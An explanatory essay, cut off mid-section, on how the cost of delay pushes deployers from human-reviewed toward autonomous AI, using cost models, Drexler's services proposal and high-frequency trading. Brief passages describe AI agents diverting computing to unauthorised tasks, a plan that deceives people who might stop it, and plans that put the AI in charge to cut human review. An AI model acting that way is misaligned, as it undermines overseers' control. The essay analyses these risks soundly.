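# How the cost of delay pushes people towards more autonomous AI

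## Delay costs and the choice between supervised and autonomous AI

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems give their work to a person to review before it takes effect, and others act on it themselves. While a system waits for a person, a shop may go an hour without taking payments, a quicker competitor may make a sale, or a patient may get worse. The delay cost is what someone loses because an action, or the release of a whole system, happens later than it could have. People weigh this loss against the damage that a person's review would have prevented. If the delay cost is large enough, they choose the faster, less supervised system, even if they would rather have kept someone in charge.

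How large the cost of delay must be for people to choose autonomous AI over supervised AI depends on how long review takes, how many errors it catches, who bears the consequences of errors, and what competitors are doing. The calculation is simple, and most disagreement about real cases is about the numbers that go into it.

### Services, agents and the position of the human

A supervised service is an AI system that does a bounded task and returns the result to people, who decide what happens next. For example, a program drafts a contract clause and a lawyer decides whether to use it. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents in much the same way, by their complex goals and limited human oversight, and opens with an example. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude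 run an office vending machine, choosing the stock, setting the prices and trying to make a profit. The machine lost money in its first month, partly because Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A person approving each sale would have caught the underpriced cubes, but would also have been doing the work Claude was meant to do.

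Whether a system is a service or an agent often depends on its settings. The same model can wait for permission in one office and run without it in another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, treats the level of autonomy as something the operator can adjust for each task and each tool.

Three common terms describe how much control a person has over an automated system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect, as when a finance clerk releases every payment. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it, as when an engineer follows an agent's file edits and can halt them. With the human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time, as when a car's airbag fires before the driver could react. Having a human on the loop is useful only if errors unfold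 more slowly than the person reacts, or if someone can undo them afterwards.

Working systems mix supervision and autonomy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes agents that pause before every consequential action, agents that act but hold the result for inspection before committing it, and agents that run alone until they meet a warning sign such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Delay arises only where the agent has to stop and wait, so two products that both advertise human oversight can cause very different amounts of delay.

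A delay cost can be absolute or competitive. An absolute delay cost is a loss from waiting that occurs however fast others act. When a hospital's freezer fails, for example, the vaccines in it spoil at the same rate whatever other hospitals do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence centers on a loss of this kind, the deaths that occur while the world waits. A competitive delay cost is a loss from being slower than a rival, and it disappears if all rivals slow down equally. A shop that changes its prices an hour after the shop next door loses an hour of sales, but if both wait the hour, neither loses any.

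### The break-even rule

Dropping supervision pays the person or firm that makes the choice when

(delay cost per hour × hours of review) + reviewer's pay > (fall in error probability due to review) × (the part of the harm the chooser bears)

The left side is the cost of reviewing one action and the right side is what the review saves the chooser on average.

Suppose an online shop's payment system has failed, and an AI agent has found a repair that it could apply at once. Each hour of downtime costs the shop $20,000. An engineer would need half an hour to check the repair, at a labour cost of $200. A bad repair would destroy customer records and cost the shop $1 million, and the check cuts the chance of that from 2% to 0.5%. The check therefore costs $10,200, nearly all of it from the delay, and reduces the expected loss by $15,000, so it is worth keeping the engineer.

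If half of the $1 million loss falls on customers who cannot recover it from the shop, the check saves the shop only $7,500, and the shop applies the repair unchecked. The customers' half is external harm, the part of the damage from an error that falls on people other than the one who chose the system. The shop also does better without the check if it bears the whole loss but its engineer is tired, on the fortieth request of the night, and the check only cuts the chance of a bad repair from 2% to 1.7%. That check saves just $3,000.

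| Case | Review saves the shop | Review costs | Choice | Delay cost at which the choice flips | Longest review that pays at $20,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive engineer, shop bears all harm | $15,000 | $10,200 | Keep review | $29,600 an hour | 44 minutes |
| Attentive engineer, half the harm external | $7,500 | $10,200 | Drop review | $14,600 an hour | 22 minutes |
| Tired engineer, shop bears all harm | $3,000 | $10,200 | Drop review | $5,600 an hour | 8 minutes |

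Judged by the shop's own costs, dropping the engineer makes sense both when the harm falls on customers and when the engineer is tired. The two cases differ once the customers' losses are counted. Dropping an attentive engineer saves $10,200 per repair but adds $15,000 of expected harm, a net loss of $4,800. Dropping a tired engineer saves the same amount and adds only $3,000 of expected harm, so the decision is sensible while the engineer is tired, and the remaining question is why the engineer was tired. Making the shop liable to its customers would fix the external harm but not the tiredness, which calls for fewer or easier requests.

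Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from having to approve many mostly harmless actions. Researchers have measured it among users of coding agents. Because of it, the effect of review depends partly on how the approval step works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a cost-benefit decision by the reviewer, and cites experiments in which people checked AI output more closely when checking took less effort or when an error would have worse consequences. It also notes that nearly all of that evidence comes from before agents could run for long stretches on their own.

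When reviewers are weak, a firm with a fixed reliability target reviews more or gives up the agent, whereas the shop, which is trying to cut costs, reviews less. *READY or Not* (2026), an analysis of AI agents in businesses, calculates the share of cases that must go to a human from how often humans get them right, a rate it assumes rather than measures. When that rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share going to review rises by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 deployment policies send every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

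The rule leaves out some costs on both sides. One is the cost of redoing the work when a reviewer finds an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this as a separate term in its model of a worker who hands tasks to AI. The term is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check finds the error, times the cost of doing the task by hand. For the shop, this cost is small. If redoing the repair takes another hour of downtime, the extra cost is 1.5% of $20,000, or $300. For an AI system that is wrong a third of the time, it could exceed the cost of the review.

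Dropping approval also saves less than it seems to because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues, the checking work moves elsewhere. Someone must decide beforehand what the agent may do, the system must keep evidence while it runs, and someone must validate the outcome and repair any damage afterwards. A user who reads only a short summary at the end may never see the step where the decisive action happened. The $10,200 in the example is therefore the most the shop could gain by removing the engineer.

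There is often an option between approving each repair beforehand and leaving the AI unsupervised. Suppose the engineer watches the repair as it runs, at the same $200, and can stop it halfway, and that this cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1.2%. Watching catches fewer errors than prior approval but causes no downtime, so it nets the shop $7,800 per repair, against $4,800 for approval. High delay costs therefore lead people to switch from approving to watching first, and to remove the human entirely only when watching catches almost nothing.

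Another limit is that the rule counts only the harm the chooser bears. A firm worth $5 million cannot lose $100 million, so it bears only a small share of the harm from the largest accidents, even where the law makes it liable for everything. The rule also uses averages, which are a poor guide to errors that nobody can reverse.

### Reviewing some actions and not others

An agent that takes thousands of actions does not force a choice between reviewing all of them and reviewing none. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book released as a preprint in October 2026, give a formula for the best share. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors propagate, because an unreviewed action may build on an earlier unreviewed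 mistake, so the harm per action grows by a factor of 1 + β*a*, where β measures how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is

T(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives −*c* + *h* + 2β*ha* = 0, and so the cheapest unreviewed share is

*a*\* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. If harm exceeds the cost of review, the best share is zero and a person should see everything. If errors do not spread at all (β = 0), the curve is a straight line and the answer is all or nothing, as in the break-even rule.

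The equation is right, but one of its examples is slightly off. With β = 1.5 and harm at "a third" of the cost of review, the book gives an unreviewed share, *a*\*, of 0.78, so people review about a fifth of the actions. A ratio of a third yields 0.67, and 0.78 requires a ratio of 0.3. The other example, with harm at 0.8 of the review cost and an unreviewed share of 0.08, is correct. Darapaneni and colleagues also write that full autonomy is never the lowest-cost choice once errors spread, but it can be if harm is low enough. At β = 1.5, this happens when harm is a quarter of the review cost or less. They state that nobody has estimated these parameters, so the shape of the curve is the useful part.

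Delay enters the formula through *c*, which is $10,200 for the shop. Take β as 1.5 and *h* as the harm that review would have removed. Where half the harm is external, *h* is $7,500 and the shop should leave 12% of its repairs unreviewed. With the tired engineer, *h* is $3,000 and the share rises to 80%. Under the break-even rule, the shop would have dropped review entirely in both cases. Accounting for propagation restores some review, because the last few unreviewed repairs are the most likely to compound earlier mistakes. If the delay cost then rises from $20,000 to $23,600 an hour, the shop should drop the tired engineer's review entirely.

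The formula treats all actions alike, but in practice an organisation would sort them into classes and set a different level of autonomy for each. Darapaneni and colleagues add two constraints that force this sorting. The law may require a human decision for some actions regardless of cost, and there may be too few reviewers for the rest. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests assigning people to changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the one who delegated the task. The last suggestion conflicts with the break-even rule, because a self-interested organisation applying that rule would leave out harm to others.

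The book also uses a result from the economics of computer security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The shop's review costs 51% of an expected loss of $20,000, yet it is still worth having in the original example. The theorem assumes that protection can be added in small amounts with diminishing returns, whereas the engineer's check removes three quarters of the risk all at once.

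*Minimal Oversight* (2026) starts from quality instead of cost. For each step of a workflow, it derives how long an agent can run before a person must review its work. This period is longer for better agents and simpler workflows, and shorter when quality requirements are stricter. The model then finds the review schedule with the lowest total cost that respects these limits. Because every review adds to the cost, that schedule always includes only the required reviews. A higher delay cost therefore changes nothing in this model unless someone relaxes the quality requirement, so the pressure to reduce delays would become pressure to relax it.

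### Two firms that both drop supervision

The shop has so far chosen without a rival, but with competitive delay cost, the value of a firm's choice also depends on what its rival chooses. Suppose two firms sell the same service and each decides whether to have people review its AI system's actions. The payoffs, invented for illustration, are each firm's profits after it pays its share of the cost of errors.

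| | Firm B supervises | Firm B drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A supervises | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 14 |
| Firm A drops supervision | A 14, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |

If B supervises, A earns 10 by supervising and 14 by dropping supervision, because faster service draws B's customers. If B drops supervision, A earns 3 by supervising and 6 by dropping it too. A does better by dropping supervision in either case, and so does B, so both drop it and earn 6, when each would have earned 10 if both had supervised. Once both are fast, customers have no reason to switch, but the extra errors from working without supervision remain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and models of races between AI developers build on it.

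With these payoffs, a penalty of more than 4 for running without supervision would make supervision the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. Repeating the choice every year can also keep firms supervising. If each firm would respond to the other dropping supervision by dropping its own for good, both keep supervising as long as they value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. This requires each firm to see whether the other is supervising, which is hard because an outsider can't tell whether a reviewer reads everything or just approves it.

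None of this follows if the delay cost is mainly absolute. If speed creates value that nobody had before, so that the payoff when both firms drop supervision rises from 6 to 12, both drop it and both gain. Outsiders may still lose, since the table includes only the firms' profits.

The same distinction changes the shop's calculation. Suppose that of the $20,000 an hour the shop loses in an outage, $5,000 is from sales that no one makes and $15,000 is from sales that go to a rival. If a rule made both shops take the half hour for review, each would gain during the other's outages roughly what it lost to the other during its own. Review would then cost a shop $2,700 per repair instead of $10,200, and would be worth the cost in every row of the earlier table, even with the tired engineer.

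### When execution gets cheaper and checking does not

The break-even rule takes the cost of review as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it will grow relative to the cost of the work itself, and that the familiar arrangement with a human in the loop is unstable for that reason. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

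The paper's core model gives each task two costs. The cost of automating it is its difficulty divided by the scale of available computing power and reusable knowledge. The cost of checking it is the expert's wage, times the time until the result shows whether the work was right, divided by the stock of human experience. Firms automate a task when automation costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check it when checking costs less than a set budget. More computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of checking, so more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

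Two feedback effects make the problem worse over time. First, people learn to judge work by doing it, and automation takes away the routine work that beginners learn from. In the model, if practice halves and nothing replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. Second, experts' corrections become training data, which further lowers the cost of automation. MIT Sloan reports Catalini's view that limiting AI to assisting people is unlikely to last under competitive pressure, the same pressure as in the two-firm game.

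The claim that computing power lowers only the cost of execution is the part of this argument most open to challenge. Catalini and colleagues allow firms to use AI as the checker, in which case the cost of checking also falls with computing power. Their conclusion therefore depends on a further assumption, that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, so it misses errors and creates false confidence. They represent this with a penalty factor that they take to be much greater than one but do not estimate. If AI checkers' errors turned out to be largely independent of those made by the AI they check, human review could become scarce without causing much harm. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also starts from the premise that agents often reduce the cost of assembling work more than the cost of defending it, but adds that better evaluation tools should weaken this effect wherever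 work is hard to defend only because of a lack of investment in such tools.

The deployer's partial liability matters about as much. In the model, firms keep deploying agents on tasks they cannot afford to check. A firm that bore all of the harm would not deploy agents on many of them. Catalini and colleagues note that each firm's spending on verification depends on the fraction of the social damage it bears, and falls to zero as that fraction does. This is the external harm in the break-even rule, applied to a whole economy, and it would be a problem even if the cost of checking stayed constant.

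The argument also depends on how long it takes to learn whether an action was right. This is easier to accept, and it limits where the argument applies. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture investment takes years to prove good or bad. Nobody can hold an action for years to see whether it was right, so when results take that long, a reviewer either relies on experienced judgement or contributes little. The argument is weak for mathematical proofs and other work that is easier to check than to produce, as the paper accepts.

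As evidence that junior workers are losing practice, the paper cites a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues documented in 2025. This decline in employment does not show that the people who remain have become worse at checking, and simulated practice might replace some of what beginners lose. There is also little direct evidence that AI is producing more than reviewers can check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions practitioners' reports of large volumes of AI-written code passing through human approval, but notes that these volumes do not show how thorough the review was or whether it ever changed a verdict.

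Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines whether firms check AI too little. In his model, AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners did not authorise, and the total amount diverted raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms. More spending on verification by every firm does not necessarily make people better off, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the reduction in diversion. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare, but a firm that made the shift alone would pay for it and leave the common risk almost unchanged.

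## Drexler's supervised AI services and the cancer-cure example

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could have the benefits of very advanced AI while using only services that they direct and check. He was responding to a scenario common among AI safety researchers, in which one system improves itself until it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything, and then pursues its own goal across the whole world. If services can do whatever such an agent could do, and nearly as fast, the cost of delay is small and people have little reason to give up supervision. One reader tested this argument on a cure for cancer, where each day of delay means more deaths.

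### Comprehensive AI Services

In Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, each service does a bounded task. His standard example is translation. A translation system could know more psychology, history and chemistry than any human translator and still only translate, because a system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals.

When someone wants a service that does not exist yet, other services help build it. They work out what the client wants, ask about unclear points, suggest designs, test the result and monitor it in use. People set the objective, choose among the suggestions and judge how well the product performs.

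AI research can speed up in the same way. It consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually take over any human task, it can gradually take over AI research. In Drexler's account, the improvement happens across the whole field as tools help to make better ones, and no single system has to rewrite itself.

Drexler's model allows agents as products with one stable and bounded job, but he saw no need for an "AGI agent", a single self-modifying system with open-ended goals. An AI system that works for hours without approval can therefore still fit his model if its task is narrow enough.

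### Why agents would offer "no compelling value"

Drexler argues against the common expectation that AGI agents would be irresistible because they would do things nothing else could.

1. People value an AI system for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. What counts is their scope, quality and reliability, and the time, cost and human effort of getting them.
2. No single service needs every ability. To meet any new demand, developers need only a general ability to add services.
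3. Adding a service is engineering work, from defining its function to testing and upgrading it, and AI can do more and more of that work.
4. An AGI agent would have to do the same work inside itself, so it offers no ability that a full set of services lacks.
5. Services keep the parts separate. Developers can test each part, restrict the information it receives and set rival systems to criticise its output, which is much harder with one opaque agent.
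6. Services grow out of existing engineering practice, whereas an AGI agent calls for conceptual breakthroughs.

Drexler concluded that there is no compelling practical reason to take on the harder and riskier project. He still expected someone to build an AGI agent unless others prevented it, and he hoped advanced services would by then be able to contain it. He also accepted that services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen criminals and make products more addictive.

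Because the first premise includes time among the things people value, an agent that delivered the same cure a year sooner would be worth more, even if its abilities were similar. Drexler therefore also needs to claim that supervision takes little time, and his reasons for this differ between kinds of work.

For research on AI itself, Drexler distinguishes three roles for people. Participation means acting inside the research process, which can slow it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for danger in order to step in. The last two, which put a human on the loop rather than in it, can go on alongside the work without holding it up. But the argument covers only basic research, such as better algorithms and training methods. Drexler explicitly leaves out applications that act on the world, a category that includes cancer treatments.

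Drexler separates tactical from strategic decisions. He accepts that speed favours direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading. But he argues that strategic choices leave people time to think, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options. In medicine, he argues that oversight "is part of the task", because law, ethics and institutional rules already require it for investment decisions, experiments on living subjects and clinical use.

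### The cancer example

Drexler quotes the example from a paper by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody needs to assign cancer research as one task. Separate systems would run experiments, model biology, compare proposals and manage projects, and people would oversee the parts that affect patients and budgets.

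The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey discussed the example in a review of Drexler's report. An agent told to cure cancer would work without further human contact, and might choose a solution that people would reject, such as uploading patients' minds to computers or freezing their bodies. Under Drexler's scheme, people would break the goal into narrower ones, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that the checking would delay a cure by hours to months compared with using an agent, and expected most people to accept the delay in exchange for lower risk.

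He then asked whether there was any realistic case in which delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent. He hadn't thought of one, but he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling. Commenters suggested high-speed stock trading. Cancer differs from that case because the harm from delay is mostly absolute.

### What the checks would cost

*Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, estimates that cancer killed 9.8 million people in 2024. That is about 1,100 deaths an hour, 26,800 a day or 817,000 a month. If a cure would have prevented all of them, a delay in McCluskey's range of hours to months would mean between a few thousand and a few million deaths.

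These are upper limits, because some patients would never get the cure. WHO and IARC's *WHO calls for urgent action* (2026) reports that availability of the 20 priority cancer medicines is 9% to 54% in low- and lower-middle-income countries and 68% to 94% in high-income ones. If a cure eventually reached half of the people who needed it, a month's delay would cause about 408,000 deaths. A slow rollout would not lower that figure by itself. If the cure took ten years to spread, starting a month late would delay every later stage by a month too, and the same number of deaths would be spread over the ten years.

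Drug development already takes many years. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval, for successful drugs of all kinds between 2011 and 2020. The three phases of trials took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the regulatory process took 1.3. Cancer drugs may be somewhat quicker. *Breast cancer drugs* gives a median of 7.8 years from the application to begin trials to US approval for breast cancer drugs, and 6.9 years for drugs against other cancers. These figures exclude discovery. *Treatment Access, Health Economics, and the Wave of a Magic Wand* puts the time from discovery to approval at 12 to 15 years, mainly because trials take so long to set up and run.

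The table shows how much of the 10.5 years an agent would save by skipping human checks, assuming that deaths stay at the 2024 rate and the cure reaches everyone.

| What the agent skips | Time saved | Share of 10.5 years | Deaths in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of checks on subtasks | 1 day | 0.03% | 27,000 |
| One month of checks | 1 month | 0.8% | 817,000 |
| Three months of checks | 3 months | 2.4% | 2.5 million |
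| The regulatory process | 1.3 years | 12% | 12.7 million |

The table includes the regulatory process for scale. It is a human check, but it already exists and is not part of Drexler's proposal. Its share is probably smaller for cancer drugs, at least in the United States. Clinical Trials Arena reports that cancer drugs approved in the United States between 2010 and 2019 took a median of 200 days from submission to approval, which is about 8% of 6.9 years. The European median was 426 days.

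Trials take up the remaining 88% of the 10.5 years. Much of that time goes on finding patients, treating them and waiting to see whether they live longer, and an unsupervised agent would have to wait too. It could skip the trials, but then neither the agent nor anyone else would know whether the cure worked.

Someone who could safely bring a cure forward by a month should do it, even if the month is under 1% of the total time, because it could still save many lives. But the small share shows that there are better ways to save time. Cutting the trial phases by a tenth would save 11 months and leave every check on the AI in place.

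Whether a month of checks is justified depends on what the checks catch. If all 20.6 million people diagnosed with cancer in a year took a treatment that killed 4% of them, as many people would die as from a month's delay. The disasters that worried Soares are so much larger that a small reduction in their probability would justify the delay. With about 8 billion people alive, a month of checks would save as many lives in expectation as the delay would lose if it cut the chance of an AI killing everyone by one in ten thousand. Nobody knows whether checks on subtasks would achieve that, but even a little confidence in them would be enough to justify a month.

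A month's delay would kill some patients, while the company running the research would lose a month of sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. So the moral pressure reaches developers mostly through others, such as patients' groups and politicians. A patient with weeks to live has a strong reason to press for the faster system, since they would survive only if the cure came a month sooner.

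The checks would be a much larger part of the delay if everything else took far less time, or if a large number of checks had to happen in sequence. If simulations of the human body became good enough to replace most trials, and the whole path took a year, three months of checks would be a quarter of it. If a research programme needed 5,000 approvals, each taking two hours and holding up the next step, the approvals would take 10,000 hours. That is nearly 14 months with reviewers working around the clock, or almost five years in office hours. McCluskey's guess of hours to months implies far fewer approvals, or approvals that run in parallel.

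### People as the slowest step

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues more generally that such changes will come. A "tool AI" is much the same as a supervised service. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If people account for a share *s* of the time, removing them makes the process 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. For cancer today, with three months of human checks in 10.5 years, the process would be about 2% faster. In the one-year version, it would be 33% faster. Better AI shortens every step except the human one, so *s* rises, and so does the speedup from removing people.

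Drexler answers that human choice can be quick. A decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of excellent options and pick one on instinct, or could approve a strategy in advance that leaves room for fast responses. Advance approval is a good answer when people can foresee the situations. Choosing on instinct is a weaker answer because it saves time by reducing scrutiny, and a reviewer who picks in seconds from options that all look excellent will not catch many errors.

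Human review may also stop adding value. Gwern points to "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed moves and people picked among them. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. In terms of the break-even rule, review had begun to add errors, so a player would have done better without it even if it took no time.

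McCluskey returned to the subject in 2022 and accepted much of this. People could still improve on chess programs for a decade or so, which he took as a sign that Drexler's services would be a stopgap that would give people more time. He also imagined a pizza company whose founder can dictate every recipe and policy to a few hundred employees, but with a few thousand has to delegate decisions and give people broad aims instead of instructions. He thought the costs of monitoring would tempt people to do the same with AI. He took the analogy as weak evidence that they would postpone this risky step until after AI had become superhuman. He guessed that human-level services would arrive months to a decade before AGI with broad, agent-like goals.

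Chess has one correct aim, and the result is known within hours. Cancer research involves choices about side effects, risk and what counts as an acceptable life, and the right answer depends partly on a person's judgement. People could therefore stay useful as reviewers for longer than they did in chess. McCluskey doubted that this would last, because people also make mistakes when they judge whether a decision fits their own values.

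Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) describes the same pressure at the top of a company. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, keeping the chief executive does not make the company more efficient. The systems then merge into one that both decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority because the risks of delegating grow and the benefits shrink as decisions become higher-level. That explains well what executives want, but it may not protect them from a competitor that has no chief executive. According to Ngo, who discussed the model with him at length, Drexler agrees that this route is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

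### Whether agents would also be more capable

Gwern would expect agents to outperform tools even if people added no delay. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next, and these choices make it better at answering questions as well as at acting. An agent can also match any tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, if it learns when to hold back. It may still be less safe, because a system that can act can also do damage.

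An adaptive medical trial, one of Gwern's examples, uses results as they arrive and can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. In the cancer example, the second and third phases together take 6.9 of the 10.5 years, so if adaptive designs cut them by a third, a cure would come 2.3 years sooner. That is about nine times the saving from dropping three months of checks. But before the trial begins, statisticians can write the rule for when to stop it, and a person can approve that rule. An adaptive trial run this way is a bounded task with a fixed end, so it would easily fit among Drexler's services.

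Ngo doubts that work divides up so neatly. While writing his comments, he kept revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how to split that process between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. He also notes that systems trained as a whole tend to outperform systems whose parts people designed. Drexler therefore faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that competes with a single agent.

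Biomedical research suits Drexler's proposal because people already divide it among laboratories, trial centres, regulators and doctors. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one generic system to learn. His view looks weaker now that a single language model can translate, write code and plan experiments. But this does not refute him, because he distinguished broad knowledge from broad goals, and a general model can still do one bounded job at a time. Deciding which ideas about cancer are worth pursuing is probably the hardest part to divide.

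Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) was sympathetic to the services model but raised the same objection. Alexander argued that if services are less effective than agents, people will eventually face pressure to build agents, and he could not understand why Drexler disagreed. In the report, Drexler argues that services need not be less effective, which is the point in dispute.

### How easily a service becomes an agent

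The cryptographer Wei Dai asked why there would be any interval between AI services and AI agents. Someone could create an agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving both access to the internet. The planning service might have been built to explain its plans to people, but a developer in a hurry could remove that feature. If building an agent first offered a chance to take over the world, that alone would be a compelling reason for some people to do it.

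Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Drexler's report, replied that two bounded services do not make a system that pursues a long-term goal. Dai objected that a plan to cure cancer could still involve deceiving anyone who might stop it. Shah agreed, but said the danger would then be in the plan, where people could at least look for it. McCluskey added that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software.

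A plan that people can read is an advantage as long as someone reads it, but *Tools want to become agents* shows how the plan itself might reduce human review. A planning system has to make the best use of its owner's resources, and the most useful of these may be the system itself, so the best plan for curing cancer could be to put the system in charge of the laboratories. Drexler suggests training AI advisers to give advice that would work well if someone followed it, without rewarding them for getting people to follow it. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but putting the AI in charge may still be the fastest plan.

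Events have supported Dai's view that agents are easy to assemble. Claude's vending machine business consisted of a language model connected to tools, and it needed none of the breakthroughs that Drexler associated with AGI agents. It also had a bounded job, so it was far from the self-modifying system he had in mind. But when switching to an agent is this easy, even a modest cost of delay can tempt people to do it. Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he described the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

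### McCluskey's warning sign

McCluskey's 2019 review proposed a way to tell whether the services model was failing. If AI developers had to switch to systems with broad goals to compete, experts should treat it as a fire alarm, because the risks would be high and something would be wrong with Drexler's picture. The switch would have to be forced, as when a careful company builds an open-ended agent because its bounded products no longer sell. A hobbyist building one out of curiosity would not count.

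AI companies have moved towards autonomy. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, they are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. This is the kind of competitive pressure McCluskey had in mind, but it concerns how long a system works without approval, while his alarm concerns how broad its goal is. An agent can work for a long time on a narrow goal, such as fixing a single software bug overnight.

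The alarm would also be hard to notice. McCluskey thought that machine learning developers could agree on which goals are broad, at least in the cases that matter, even if they could not explain the boundary to anyone else. Drexler's view that there is no clear line between broad and narrow goals makes that doubtful. A company could widen its system's task a little with each release, from fixing a bug to maintaining a product to running the business that sells it, without ever having to announce that it had changed the goal.

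## High-frequency trading without human approval of trades

High-frequency trading firms, the example that commenters gave McCluskey, use computers to buy and sell shares and other assets within fractions of a second, usually earning very little on each trade. Nobody approves individual trades, because waiting for a person would nearly always make them too late. The case is unusually well documented because exchanges time-stamp every order and regulators have investigated the worst failures in detail.

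### Why the slower trader loses

Suppose a company's shares trade on two exchanges, A and B, at about £10. A market maker, a firm that makes money by constantly offering to buy and to sell, is offering to sell 1,000 of the company's shares on exchange B at £10.00.

1. A large buyer on exchange A pushes the price there up to £10.02. The market maker's offer on B is now a stale quote, a price that no longer matches what the shares are worth.
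2. Computers at several firms receive the new price from A at almost the same moment.
3. The market maker's computer sends B a message to cancel the offer. The other firms' computers send B orders to buy at £10.00.
4. Exchange B processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
5. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody gains. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival buys at £10.00, can sell at £10.02, and makes £20 at the market maker's expense. Every later message fails.

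Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the time a message takes to arrive. It requires no secret information and hardly any judgement, because everyone sees the same price change and knows what to do about it. A person who had to approve each message would be too slow to get the shares as a buyer, and as a market maker would keep selling at the old price.

Even a fast market maker usually loses the race to cancel its offer. If it is one of five equally fast firms, its cancellation arrives first in one race out of five, so it loses £16 per race on average. To cover this loss, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay the difference.

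### Faster traders and the same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied these races using exchange records accurate to the millisecond. They compared the E-mini, a futures contract, with SPY, a fund that trades like a share. Both follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their prices move together over longer periods, but not over a millisecond, because one of them always moves first. Until the other catches up, a trader can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one.

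According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the study found that the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A trader who took 50 milliseconds to react could have caught more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but would have missed most of them in 2011. But the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same.

In these races, the first order to arrive takes the whole profit at the stale price, so a rival can win only by arriving sooner. The size of the profit depends on how far one price moves before the other follows, which depends mostly on the news. Better equipment changes who wins and how quickly, but it doesn't reduce the profit available, as competition normally does when rivals offer customers better terms.

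The firms compete the profit away by spending it on speed. Suppose the opportunities in a market are worth $100 million a year and five equally fast firms each expect to win $20 million of that. A firm that could win every race by paying $15 million for a faster link would raise its profit by $65 million. Once all five have bought the link, each expects to win $20 million again but has spent $15 million. This is the two-firm game with more players. The Richmond Fed gives the real example of a $300 million cable that cut communication time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

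*Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) describes a similar pattern after announcements of economic statistics. Prices of SPY and the E-mini react to surprises within five milliseconds. Trading quickly on the news earns about $19,000 per announcement in SPY and $50,000 in the E-mini, and these profits have not grown as prices have reacted faster.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

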